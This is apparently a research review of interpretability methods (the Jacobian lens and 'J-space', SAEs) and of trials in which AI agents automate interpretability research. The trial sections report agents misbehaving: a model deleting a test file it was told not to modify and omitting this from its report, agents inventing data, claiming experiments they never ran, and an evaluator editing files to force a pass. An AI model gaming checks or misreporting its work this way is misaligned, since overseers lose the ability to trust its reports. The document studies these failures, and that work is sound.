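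To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them in its activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" doesn't appear in the prompt or the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", a swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged. After the swap, the model answers "6".

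The researchers repeated this on many other questions and counted a swap as successful if the answer matching the new word became the model's top prediction.

| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | 54% on Haiku 4.5, 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and 70% on Opus 4.5 |
| A country, month, animal or number, across 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192, or 101 of 192 at double strength |
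| The part of a separate probe that word directions could reproduce, in 90 two-step questions | 61% |
| The rest of the same probe | 28%, or 6% with the relevant word directions held fixed |

In the spider example, the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. The researchers tested this by also swapping the answers. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

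The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the word directions are special. The researchers made the probe without the lens, and word directions could reproduce only 10% to 15% of its variance. Yet this part affected the answers much more than the rest of the probe did.

### A global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues think the word directions play a role similar to the workspace in global workspace theory from neuroscience. In this theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many processes can use it. People can report this information and reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

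The researchers call the set of activations that a few word directions can reproduce the J-space. About 25 word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across many layers, the model could hardly answer two-step questions, but it did nearly as well as before at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. It also coped much better with maths problems when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

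The lens can also detect a concept that the model isn't using. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish. The lens had detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so only the swaps showed which tasks relied on it.

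Some of the evidence for a workspace follows from the method. The lens selects directions that affect the model's output, so it isn't surprising, as Gurnee and colleagues accept, that these directions affect the model's reports about itself. The results on reasoning steps the model doesn't write out are more informative, because the definition of the "spider" direction doesn't require it to affect the model's answer about the number of legs.

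The lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or it represents them in a way the lens misses, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The workspace seems to start about a third of the way through the network, but this may only be because the lens doesn't work in earlier layers. To check, the researchers mixed the input vectors for two countries and measured the resulting activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations were also a mixture. From about the point where the workspace seemed to start, they were close to those for one country or the other. This suggests that something in the model does change there.

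The comparison with the brain is looser. Gurnee and colleagues didn't find clearly separate processes competing to enter the workspace, and information passes forward through the layers instead of circulating as it does in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and they write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, but the main swap experiments are on Claude models.

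### Did the experiments produce a new concept?

The J-space is a good candidate for a concept that came out of experiments. Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. They then found that the same representations carried unspoken steps in reasoning, changed when the model was told to think about something, and could be used by the model in many tasks. If the J-space were an arbitrary selection of directions, we wouldn't expect these properties to go together.

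The concept has also led to a new prediction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations then improved without the interruption, even though they hadn't trained it to act differently there. Removing the relevant word directions undid most of the improvement.

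The new concept depended on a borrowed theory and a better instrument as well as many experiments. The researchers took the workspace from neuroscience, as earlier interpretability researchers had taken sparse coding, and they needed the mathematical idea of averaging derivatives to look for it. The older logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents words in the same way, picks up much of the same structure, but less reliably.

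The lens also avoids some of the problems with features. It defines each direction by its effect on a particular word, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary and then guess what its entries mean. Everyone who uses the same model and texts should get the same directions, whereas SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn different features. But there are more word directions than dimensions, so researchers can still describe one activation in many ways, and they have to choose how many directions to allow in each description. They also learn little from the lens about the other 90% or more of the variance.

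### Finding problems and explaining them

The successes on frontier models support the view that useful work doesn't need an agreed theory. Anthropic's researchers found worrying episodes, traced a language fault to bad data and changed models' answers in predictable ways. More work of this kind, such as reading more flagged transcripts, would probably uncover more problems.

Explaining those problems was harder. Anthropic found that some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, became more common during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training. The researchers tried to trace this to particular latents, but a latent's effect often changed during training, so they couldn't attribute the behaviour simply to a latent becoming more or less active. In some cases, they made more progress by searching the training data for key phrases or commands.

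The newer tools only partly fill this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as a black box that can't reveal the algorithm a model uses or how representations combine across layers. The Jacobian lens does better, because it can show that a model first identifies a spider and then uses this to find the number of legs. But it doesn't show how the network gets from "spider" to "8". By the standards of causal abstraction, researchers have found an intermediate variable but not the steps that connect it to the answer.

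The lack of an agreed theory matters most when researchers can't check a tool's output independently. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, and didn't mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of positions, but the researchers found no SAE latents for being graded. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small. A larger SAE, which would take more labour and computing power, might settle the matter. If the larger SAE also had no such latent, the researchers would have to decide whether the verbalizer's references to a grader were false or the model represented the grader in a form that SAEs can't detect.

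## Trials of AI agents doing interpretability research

AI agents can now train SAEs, search dictionaries and run causal tests, so trials of these agents are the closest thing we have to an experiment on adding researcher hours. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may fail at something a competent person could do in the same time, and because in most trials people had already chosen the question, the tools and the scoring method.

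### Improving SAEs overnight

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations. The data contain about 16,000 known features that overlap and correlate, which makes them hard to recover. Claude worked in a loop of "research sprints". In each sprint, it came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the results. Training each SAE took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The researcher steered Claude by adding or removing ideas in a task file.

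The benchmark's two main scores are F1 and the average cosine similarity between the latents' directions and the true ones. F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. The best existing design, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.78. This kind of SAE learns nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. A logistic regression probe, which learns from the correct answers, had an F1 of 0.97.

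Claude raised F1 to 0.95 by the next morning. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, it raised F1 to 0.97 and similarity to 0.84. Five changes produced the improvement.

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start with more active latents and gradually reduce the number | An option in the researcher's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the errors of intermediate groups from altering the smaller groups inside them | An option in the researcher's code, which the researcher hinted at |
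| Correct the encoder's first answer | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort latents by how often they are active before grouping them | The researcher |

The 2010 paper describes a method called LISTA. An ordinary encoder computes all its coefficients in one step, so overlap between directions can make it pick a feature that isn't there. Suppose an SAE can use only two latents at a time. Latents A and B are perpendicular, C is perpendicular to B, and C has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with A. An activation contains A at 1 and B at 0.5. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, its readings are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so it picks A and C instead of A and B.

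Claude's encoder then computes what this answer leaves unexplained. Subtracting A at 1 and C at 0.6 from the activation leaves 0.5B − 0.6C, which gives readings of −0.36 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.6 for C. The encoder adds 0.3 times these to its first readings, which gives 0.89 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.42 for C, and it now selects A and B.

A single correction worked best. With more than three, or when the SAEs learned more of the procedure in training, they explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well. In a language model, where the true features aren't known, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

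The researcher had never heard of LISTA, but thinks an expert in older dictionary-learning methods would have found it obvious to try. A commenter added that interpretability researchers had already experimented with related algorithms in 2024. Claude therefore supplied existing knowledge the researcher lacked, much as a neuroscientist might have told the field about sparse coding a few years earlier. Such help can save a lot of time, but it doesn't provide a new account of what an SAE should look for.

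Claude also needed supervision. In one sprint, a bug kept its code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake and repeated the sprint only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. It tended to keep building on its first successes and needed nudging to try something different.

The directions probably could not have improved much beyond their score of 0.84, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features. When the researcher trained a decoder of this size on the true feature activations, similarity reached only about 0.87. Claude had closed about two-thirds of the gap between 0.78 and 0.87. The researcher doubts that an SAE of this size could go much beyond 0.87 without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

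Nobody has yet confirmed the gains on language models. Claude's encoder seemed to break there with the correction set to 0.3, and with smaller corrections the researcher couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. Because SAEBench scores are noisy, a proper test of one change can cost more than $1,000 in computing. The researcher also suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one artificial dataset. This looks like what we would expect if unclear concepts were holding research back, but so far the tests on language models have been too weak to show whether anything improved.

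### Mistaking luck for progress

Another researcher reported in the comments that a group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task. Their method checks whether each active latent helps the reconstruction and switches off those that don't, about a third of the total. The commenter who had mentioned the 2024 experiments was worried about this kind of automated research. Agents can try far more ideas than people can, and if they choose the best one by the same score they report, some of the improvement will be luck.

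Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference, and the choice of random seed makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of the 100 will appear to raise the score by 0.025. If the agent then builds on that change and tries another 100, it can report steady progress without having found a real improvement. The commenter pointed to an automated run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the last "improvement" was a change of random seed.

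The commenter had seen the same problem in work on probes for Google's Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. The researchers gave it a simple script for training a probe, and it closed about half of the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible performance. But the researchers attribute an early drop in error to "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to do better on their chosen measure.

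The researchers measured the final gain more fairly on test data, so the result isn't all luck. Retraining the winning design from several new seeds would be another good check. The researchers also recommend tracking measures that the system isn't trying to improve. But they found that building a sound environment for AlphaEvolve took a lot of work, which reduces the human labour it saves.

### Finding and labelling latents

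Agents can also do the more routine job of finding a latent for a given concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as cats, Portuguese and tax filing. For each concept, an agent had to find the best latent among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE. It wrote test sentences, saw which latents they activated and submitted one latent. The researchers then used texts and prompts the agent hadn't seen to compare this latent with one that experts had chosen.

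| Measure | Best agent | Experts' latent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence: how the latent ranks against the rest of the dictionary on texts about the concept | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100, by definition |
| Selectivity: how well it separates these texts from others, including deceptively similar ones | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering: how much it adds the concept to the model's answers | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
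| Average of the three | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

Some of the agents' experiments were good. Claude Opus 5 found a latent that was active on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The latent was active on these too, so Opus 5 rejected it as a detector of the letters "cat". When searching for a Portuguese latent, the same model designed a suitable experiment but misread the result, submitting a latent that had been more active on its English test sentence (4.50) than on its Portuguese one (3.81).

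Testing more latents didn't reliably improve scores. Opus 5 tested about 80 per concept and averaged 65.4, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested about 14 and averaged 65.0.

The design of the test partly explains the steering gap. The interface showed agents when latents were active but not the effects of steering with them, while some of the experts' latents came from public collections of steering examples. An agent that could try steering before submitting an answer might do much better.

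The overall score also depends on a decision about what counts as the right latent. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a latent with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.8, compared with 85.0 for the experts' latent. But it was only weakly active, and its average position in the dictionary was about 49 times lower. Its prominence score was therefore 4 out of 100, which brought its overall score down to 64. Which latent better represents Portuguese depends on what the researcher wants from a latent, and the researcher can't settle that by searching more.

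*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests whether extra work improves the labels of latents. Its system, InterpAgent, writes a label based on the texts that activate a latent most, then tests the label on new prompts and revises it up to four times. Seven automatic measures rank all the versions. A revised label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

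These win rates don't show that the extra rounds of revision improved the typical label. Four of the five candidates were revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than the label from any single round.

Individual cases are more persuasive. One latent was originally labelled as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels correctly specified that the text had to be informal French. InterpAgent also found neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand in a weight-sparse model. It needs prompts with group labels, such as different kinds of Python syntax, to find candidates like these, though it can generate the prompts itself. Within those limits, it seems to have replaced some skilled human work.

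### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of working out what each part of a circuit does. They used six circuits that people had already analysed. In two of the tasks, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". People supplied 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, then designed its own experiments, such as swapping activations between prompts, and made an average of 14 tool calls per component. They used GPT-5 to judge the agent's explanations by matching them to the published ones.

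For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same Claude model a fixed set of experimental results and asked it for an explanation in a single pass. This system did about as well as the agent, so being able to run more experiments brought no consistent gain. That seems to count against the view that interpretability is held back by a shortage of researcher hours, but the researchers found several reasons to distrust the scores.

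One problem was that the systems could answer from memory. When asked about the circuit for predicting "Mary", Claude listed the attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. To see how much this mattered, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Both systems got much worse once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so neither was relying on memory alone. With less shuffling, their scores barely changed, possibly because they remembered the answer or because the real pattern was still visible.

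The human answers used to grade the agent were also a problem. One paper had called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head accurately could therefore lose marks. To correct the answer key, researchers would have to decide how consistent a head's behaviour must be to justify a label. They might also have to reconsider whether heads are the right parts to label, since researchers using weight decomposition have traced previous-token attention to components that work across several heads.

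Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The measure scores any grouping of a circuit's heads between −1 and 1. On five tasks, random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and the published human groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21. The agent found some structure, but even the human groupings scored far below 1. The measure can show that heads are interchangeable, but not what they do.

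Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that carry out known programs, so that they didn't have to rely on doubtful human answers. Their agent, HyVE, receives the location of a circuit, observes each component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. The table shows results for three of the models they used to run HyVE. The last column comes from a separate test in which human raters judged explanations of a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers.

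| Model running HyVE | Quality of planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors | Programs correctly described | Llama components correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% | 1 of 10 |

In a sample that people checked, nearly all of the hypotheses these three models proposed followed from what the models had observed. The more common problems were tests that missed part of the hypothesis and code that failed because of ordinary programming mistakes. Better software tools could fix many of these failures.

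Gemini's results are a reason to be cautious about relying on benchmarks. It was the best of the three at describing the artificial programs but by far the worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes. One circuit with ten components is a small test, but the difference is large.

A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent did the research. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the programs correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it ran causal tests in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it guessed the program from examples without loading the transformer. On a network where nobody knows the answer, we would have to read the agent's code to find out how it reached its answer.

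### Checking the agents' work

Goodfire's researchers have met similar problems in daily use. *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's Scribe, an agent that writes and runs experiments in a notebook. When given an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and asked to find interesting features, Scribe found a latent for ribosomal RNA that Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported in a preprint. This shows that an agent can handle a loosely stated task, although a rediscovery is weaker evidence than a new finding, as with the published circuits. Goodfire also values the agents' broad knowledge, since a specialist in machine learning might not notice that TAA, TAG and TGA are the three sequences that mark where a cell stops building a protein.

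Goodfire's agents were too optimistic. When a bug stopped an agent from getting real data, it sometimes made data up. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" or accepted 100% accuracy without suspecting an error. Goodfire now uses other agents as critics, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. The company still considers human checking the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

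*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Claude Code that examines a project's report and code, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold in new settings. Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 interpretability projects: ten in which agents replicated published work, ten in which agents pursued open questions, and ten done by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one inconsistency or similar flaw in their reasoning.

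Some of these failures were minor, such as a missing package, but others undermined the conclusion. One agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another claimed its circuit was important, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. The human projects also had problems, including missing code for experiments that the papers reported. The reported failure rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers ran the evaluator three times and counted a failure if it appeared in any run.

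Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects. The evaluator caught 67 of these and found another 51 that the experts had missed. If all 51 are genuine, the experts found 63% of the known failures and the evaluator found 86%. The experts were three of the researchers themselves, and each project had only one expert reviewer. However, they rated the evaluator's judgements highly.

Human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project. If 100 agents each finished one project every working day, checking a week's 500 projects would take 1,100 hours, or about 28 people working full time. The evaluator usually took less than half an hour to check an agent's project, so it could save reviewers much of this time.

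However, in early runs the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, which its instructions forbade. In a talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes reviewing and trusting agents' experiments as the new bottleneck, and says that his team, which built the evaluator, doesn't know how to evaluate it. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) reports that agents know the vocabulary of research but often not what the procedures involve. For example, an agent would say it had run an ablation study when its code contained none.

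Some disagreements between the evaluator and the experts came from different ideas of what it means for a finding to generalise, not from carelessness. The evaluator might count it as success if the early layers of a second model did roughly the same job as those of the first, while the experts wanted the specific mechanism to carry over. Faster checking won't settle this, because somebody has to decide how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same.

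### Research with and without a score

Two wider trials help show how much depends on having a good measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the results were scored on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help.

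The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers had to design their methods in one attempt. It still shows that automated labour can be very productive when researchers agree on what counts as success. The agents didn't have to explain why a model was deceptive, so the comparison doesn't show that they could make similar progress on interpretability.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, according to the papers' original authors. Two papers are a small sample, and their authors may prefer answers that resemble their own.

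The trials therefore ran into different limits. In the SAE run, ideas were easy to test on artificial data, but progress stopped because there was no reliable measure for language models that was practical to run. Better datasets and more computing would help with part of that. Agents that explain circuits were hard to trust, because neither the final answer nor the report showed whether they had tested their claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the resulting risk that agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, which both people and other agents could miss. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could carry out experiments but not draw answers from them.

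Barez and colleagues report that agents gained no clear benefit from interpretability tools such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The tools may be poor, or the agents may not yet know how to use them. If human experts gained more from the same tools, the second explanation would be more likely.

The agents' failures on open-ended questions are also weaker evidence that unclear concepts are the bottleneck than they first appear. People had already written papers on both questions, so the agents lacked something that human researchers had. A better agent, or more hours from a person, might have been enough. To show that unclear concepts are the limit, we would need questions that capable people also can't answer after a lot of work, such as what makes one of several equally accurate explanations the right one.

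## Whether automation can supply missing concepts

Even if unclear concepts are holding interpretability research back, AI agents could help if they found the missing concepts themselves. In most trials so far, people chose the question and the tools, so the agents had little opportunity to try. Optimists argue that developers could reward agents for concepts that turn out to be useful, or that experiments that need few resources would let agents try many ideas and drop the bad ones. Sceptics doubt that anyone can reliably check whether a new concept is good.

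### Rewarding useful concepts

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* describes how to turn the search for concepts into a task with a score. It counts any method that looks inside a model as interpretability, provided that the method beats ones that only study the model's behaviour. The plan involves a target model, a research agent that invents methods, and a second agent that uses them. Each round works roughly as follows:

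1. The research agent works on some practice tasks and writes a new interpretability method as computer code.
2. The method processes the target model's weights and activations and saves a result, such as a set of circuits.
3. The second agent attempts tasks that the research agent hasn't seen, first without the saved result and then with it.
4. The research agent earns a reward for any gain in accuracy and any saving in computing power.
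5. Training adjusts the research agent, and the next round begins.

The tasks are questions about the target model that take a lot of work to answer by experiment. One such question is which of 1,000 training examples would improve the model most. Researchers can find out by training on each example separately, and they can then use the answer to grade any number of methods. The author thinks that about 25 tasks would be enough.

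The unseen tasks are the best part of the plan. A linear probe trained for one question is usually little help with another, so the research agent has to find structure that is useful for many questions. Researchers also don't have to agree on a measure of simplicity first, which surprise accounting would require.

But they do have to decide how much saved computing power is worth. Suppose method X raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and saves nothing, while method Y leaves accuracy unchanged and saves 600 units of computing. If each unit is worth 0.01 points, X scores 10 and Y scores 6. If each is worth 0.02 points, Y scores 12 and ranks above X. The author concedes that the reward might work only with precisely tuned weights, and that finding them by trial and error could take too many resources. In that case, the plan would need some theoretical progress after all.

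The unseen tasks also become a weaker test over time, because training adjusts the research agent according to its score on them. As in the overnight runs on SAEs, some of the apparent progress would be luck. The author therefore wants another set of tasks for the final test.

A more basic problem is that an agent can earn the reward without explaining anything. A small, fast copy of the target model might predict its behaviour on many tasks using little compute, yet be just as hard to understand. One commenter pointed out that the saved result need not be interpretable in any straightforward way. The author agreed that the result might not count as interpretability in the current sense, and required only that another AI system could use it without special training. *Automated interp Research Agenda* is stricter and requires an explanation to describe what happened inside the model in terms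 that a doctor, for example, can reason about.

### Which outcomes would help people?

The author gives credences for five possible outcomes. The last column of the table is this report's inference, though the author also expects the third outcome to give human researchers no systematic insight.

| Outcome | Credence | Would people gain usable concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reverse engineering, into parts that correspond to concepts people have | 5% | Yes |
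| New kinds of parts, perhaps generalising circuits or features, that explain much of the model's performance | 35% | Probably, after a lot of study |
| A collection of separate tools for separate tasks | 25% | No |
| Methods that only optimise the model's inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every task | 15% | No |
| Something else | 20% | Unclear |

On this reading, people would gain usable concepts in 40% to 60% of cases. But these credences are conditional on the search producing methods far better than any people have designed. If there were only an even chance of that, the figure would fall to 20% to 30%. The credences also describe where progress would stall for a year, so a later method might still do better.

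In the second outcome, the new parts might leave about one order of magnitude of computing power unexplained, meaning roughly that a model rebuilt from them would perform as well as one trained with a tenth as much computing power. Researchers have come close to this on a smaller scale, with the SAE for one layer of GPT-4 and the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Neither result settled what a feature or a mechanism is. The new parts would therefore also have to make predictions on unseen tasks easier, and people would still have to work out what the parts were.

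The author suggests that surprise accounting, or a penalty on the length of the saved result, could prevent the third and fourth outcomes. Researchers would then have to choose a language for measuring length, which is one of the choices the plan was supposed to avoid.

### A forecast for 2027 to 2030

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts, with 66% confidence, that agents will become able to automate interpretability research, including inventing new paradigms, between 2027 and 2030. The forecast uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The forecast also relies on guesses that inventing paradigms requires a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours, or 1 to 25 working weeks, and that horizons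 double every 100 to 250 days.

In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. We can use this to update the forecast:

log₂(40/16) ≈ 1.3 doublings, and 1.3 × 100 ≈ 130 days

log₂(1,000/16) ≈ 6 doublings, and 6 × 250 ≈ 1,500 days

Counting from May 2026, agents would reach the required horizon between September 2026 and June 2030. The dates could be somewhat earlier because 16 hours was a minimum.

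The early end of this range was about right for the horizon itself. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press reports on the update, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 to 1,000 hours in about 17 months, by the spring of 2028.

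The same update gives us a good reason to doubt that horizons measure the ability to invent concepts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to what interpretability researchers find hard. To compare models with people fairly, we would also need to know how often METR's staff find a person's designs useful.

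METR built its earlier estimates mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work. If the horizon for inventing concepts were 100 times shorter than the horizon for software, agents would need another 6.6 doublings, adding 660 to 1,660 days to the forecast.

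We also don't know how many hours it takes a person to invent a concept. METR usually averages only the times of people who complete a task. For superposition, this would leave out the years in which researchers made little progress on neurons with several meanings. METR's contractors are experienced professionals, but they start each task with little context, whereas someone who develops a new paradigm may have worked on the problem for years.

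Even for software, estimates of long horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person at least 8 hours, and in May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He says the horizon at 80% reliability for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

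The forecast could also be too pessimistic. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. Agents may therefore not need a horizon of 1,000 hours if they can find concepts by testing thousands of short, independent ideas, though they would if each idea depended on what they had learned from the last.

### Can anyone check a new concept?

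In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, people can test ideas with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think and argue. Carlsmith is most worried about automating conceptual research, because people have a poor record of resolving disagreements about it, and developers need reliable judgements to train AI systems and tell whether they are improving.

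Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on how people can check the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it. By this standard, much of interpretability's conceptual work is the easier kind, which experiments can test. He lists tracing circuits and intervening on them among his examples of empirical research. In the Othello experiments, "mine" and "yours" was a new way to describe the board, and an ordinary linear probe showed that it was better. It is harder to test which XOR explanation is right, because the rival explanations have already passed the available experiments.

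A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks that Carlsmith underestimates how much normal science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both figures. The commenter explains the difference by saying that one experiment wasn't measuring what the researchers thought it was. For instance, the chemicals may leave the gap between the cells well before the cells reabsorb them. Someone who trusted only repeatable measurements might never think of this and conclude instead that biology is messy.

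Interpretability has had similar trouble with its measurements. An agent could train SAEs on random networks a thousand times and get good description scores every time. It would learn nothing from this unless it suspected that the scores don't measure understanding.

Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests such an explanation, experiments can test it. The commenter agreed that people can usually check a suggestion but pointed out that they can't check the absence of one. If an AI system flags an important distinction missing from a theory, people can look into it, but if it finds none, no experiment will confirm that nothing is missing. Suppose an agent reports 20 conceptual errors in the literature and people confirm 18 of them. This shows that the agent is usually right when it reports an error, but not how many errors it missed.

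Carlsmith thinks this difficulty also arises outside alignment. A company that asks an AI system for a better network design can't tell how many good designs the system failed to suggest. The company has a strong commercial reason to solve this problem, so someone will probably work on it. But an overlooked concept may matter more in safety research, because a safety team that lacks the right concept may approve a dangerous model, while a company with a mediocre design loses some money.

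Researchers could estimate how much agents miss by testing them on discoveries that people have already made. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes giving agents records of projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, then comparing how the agents continue the work with what people did. For interpretability, a good test might be a puzzle like the Othello one, with the failed linear probes included and the solution left out. An agent would fail this test if it only trained larger probes and didn't find the missing concept.

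Other statements from 2026 also suggest that automation works best when results are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports good results but cautions that they may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

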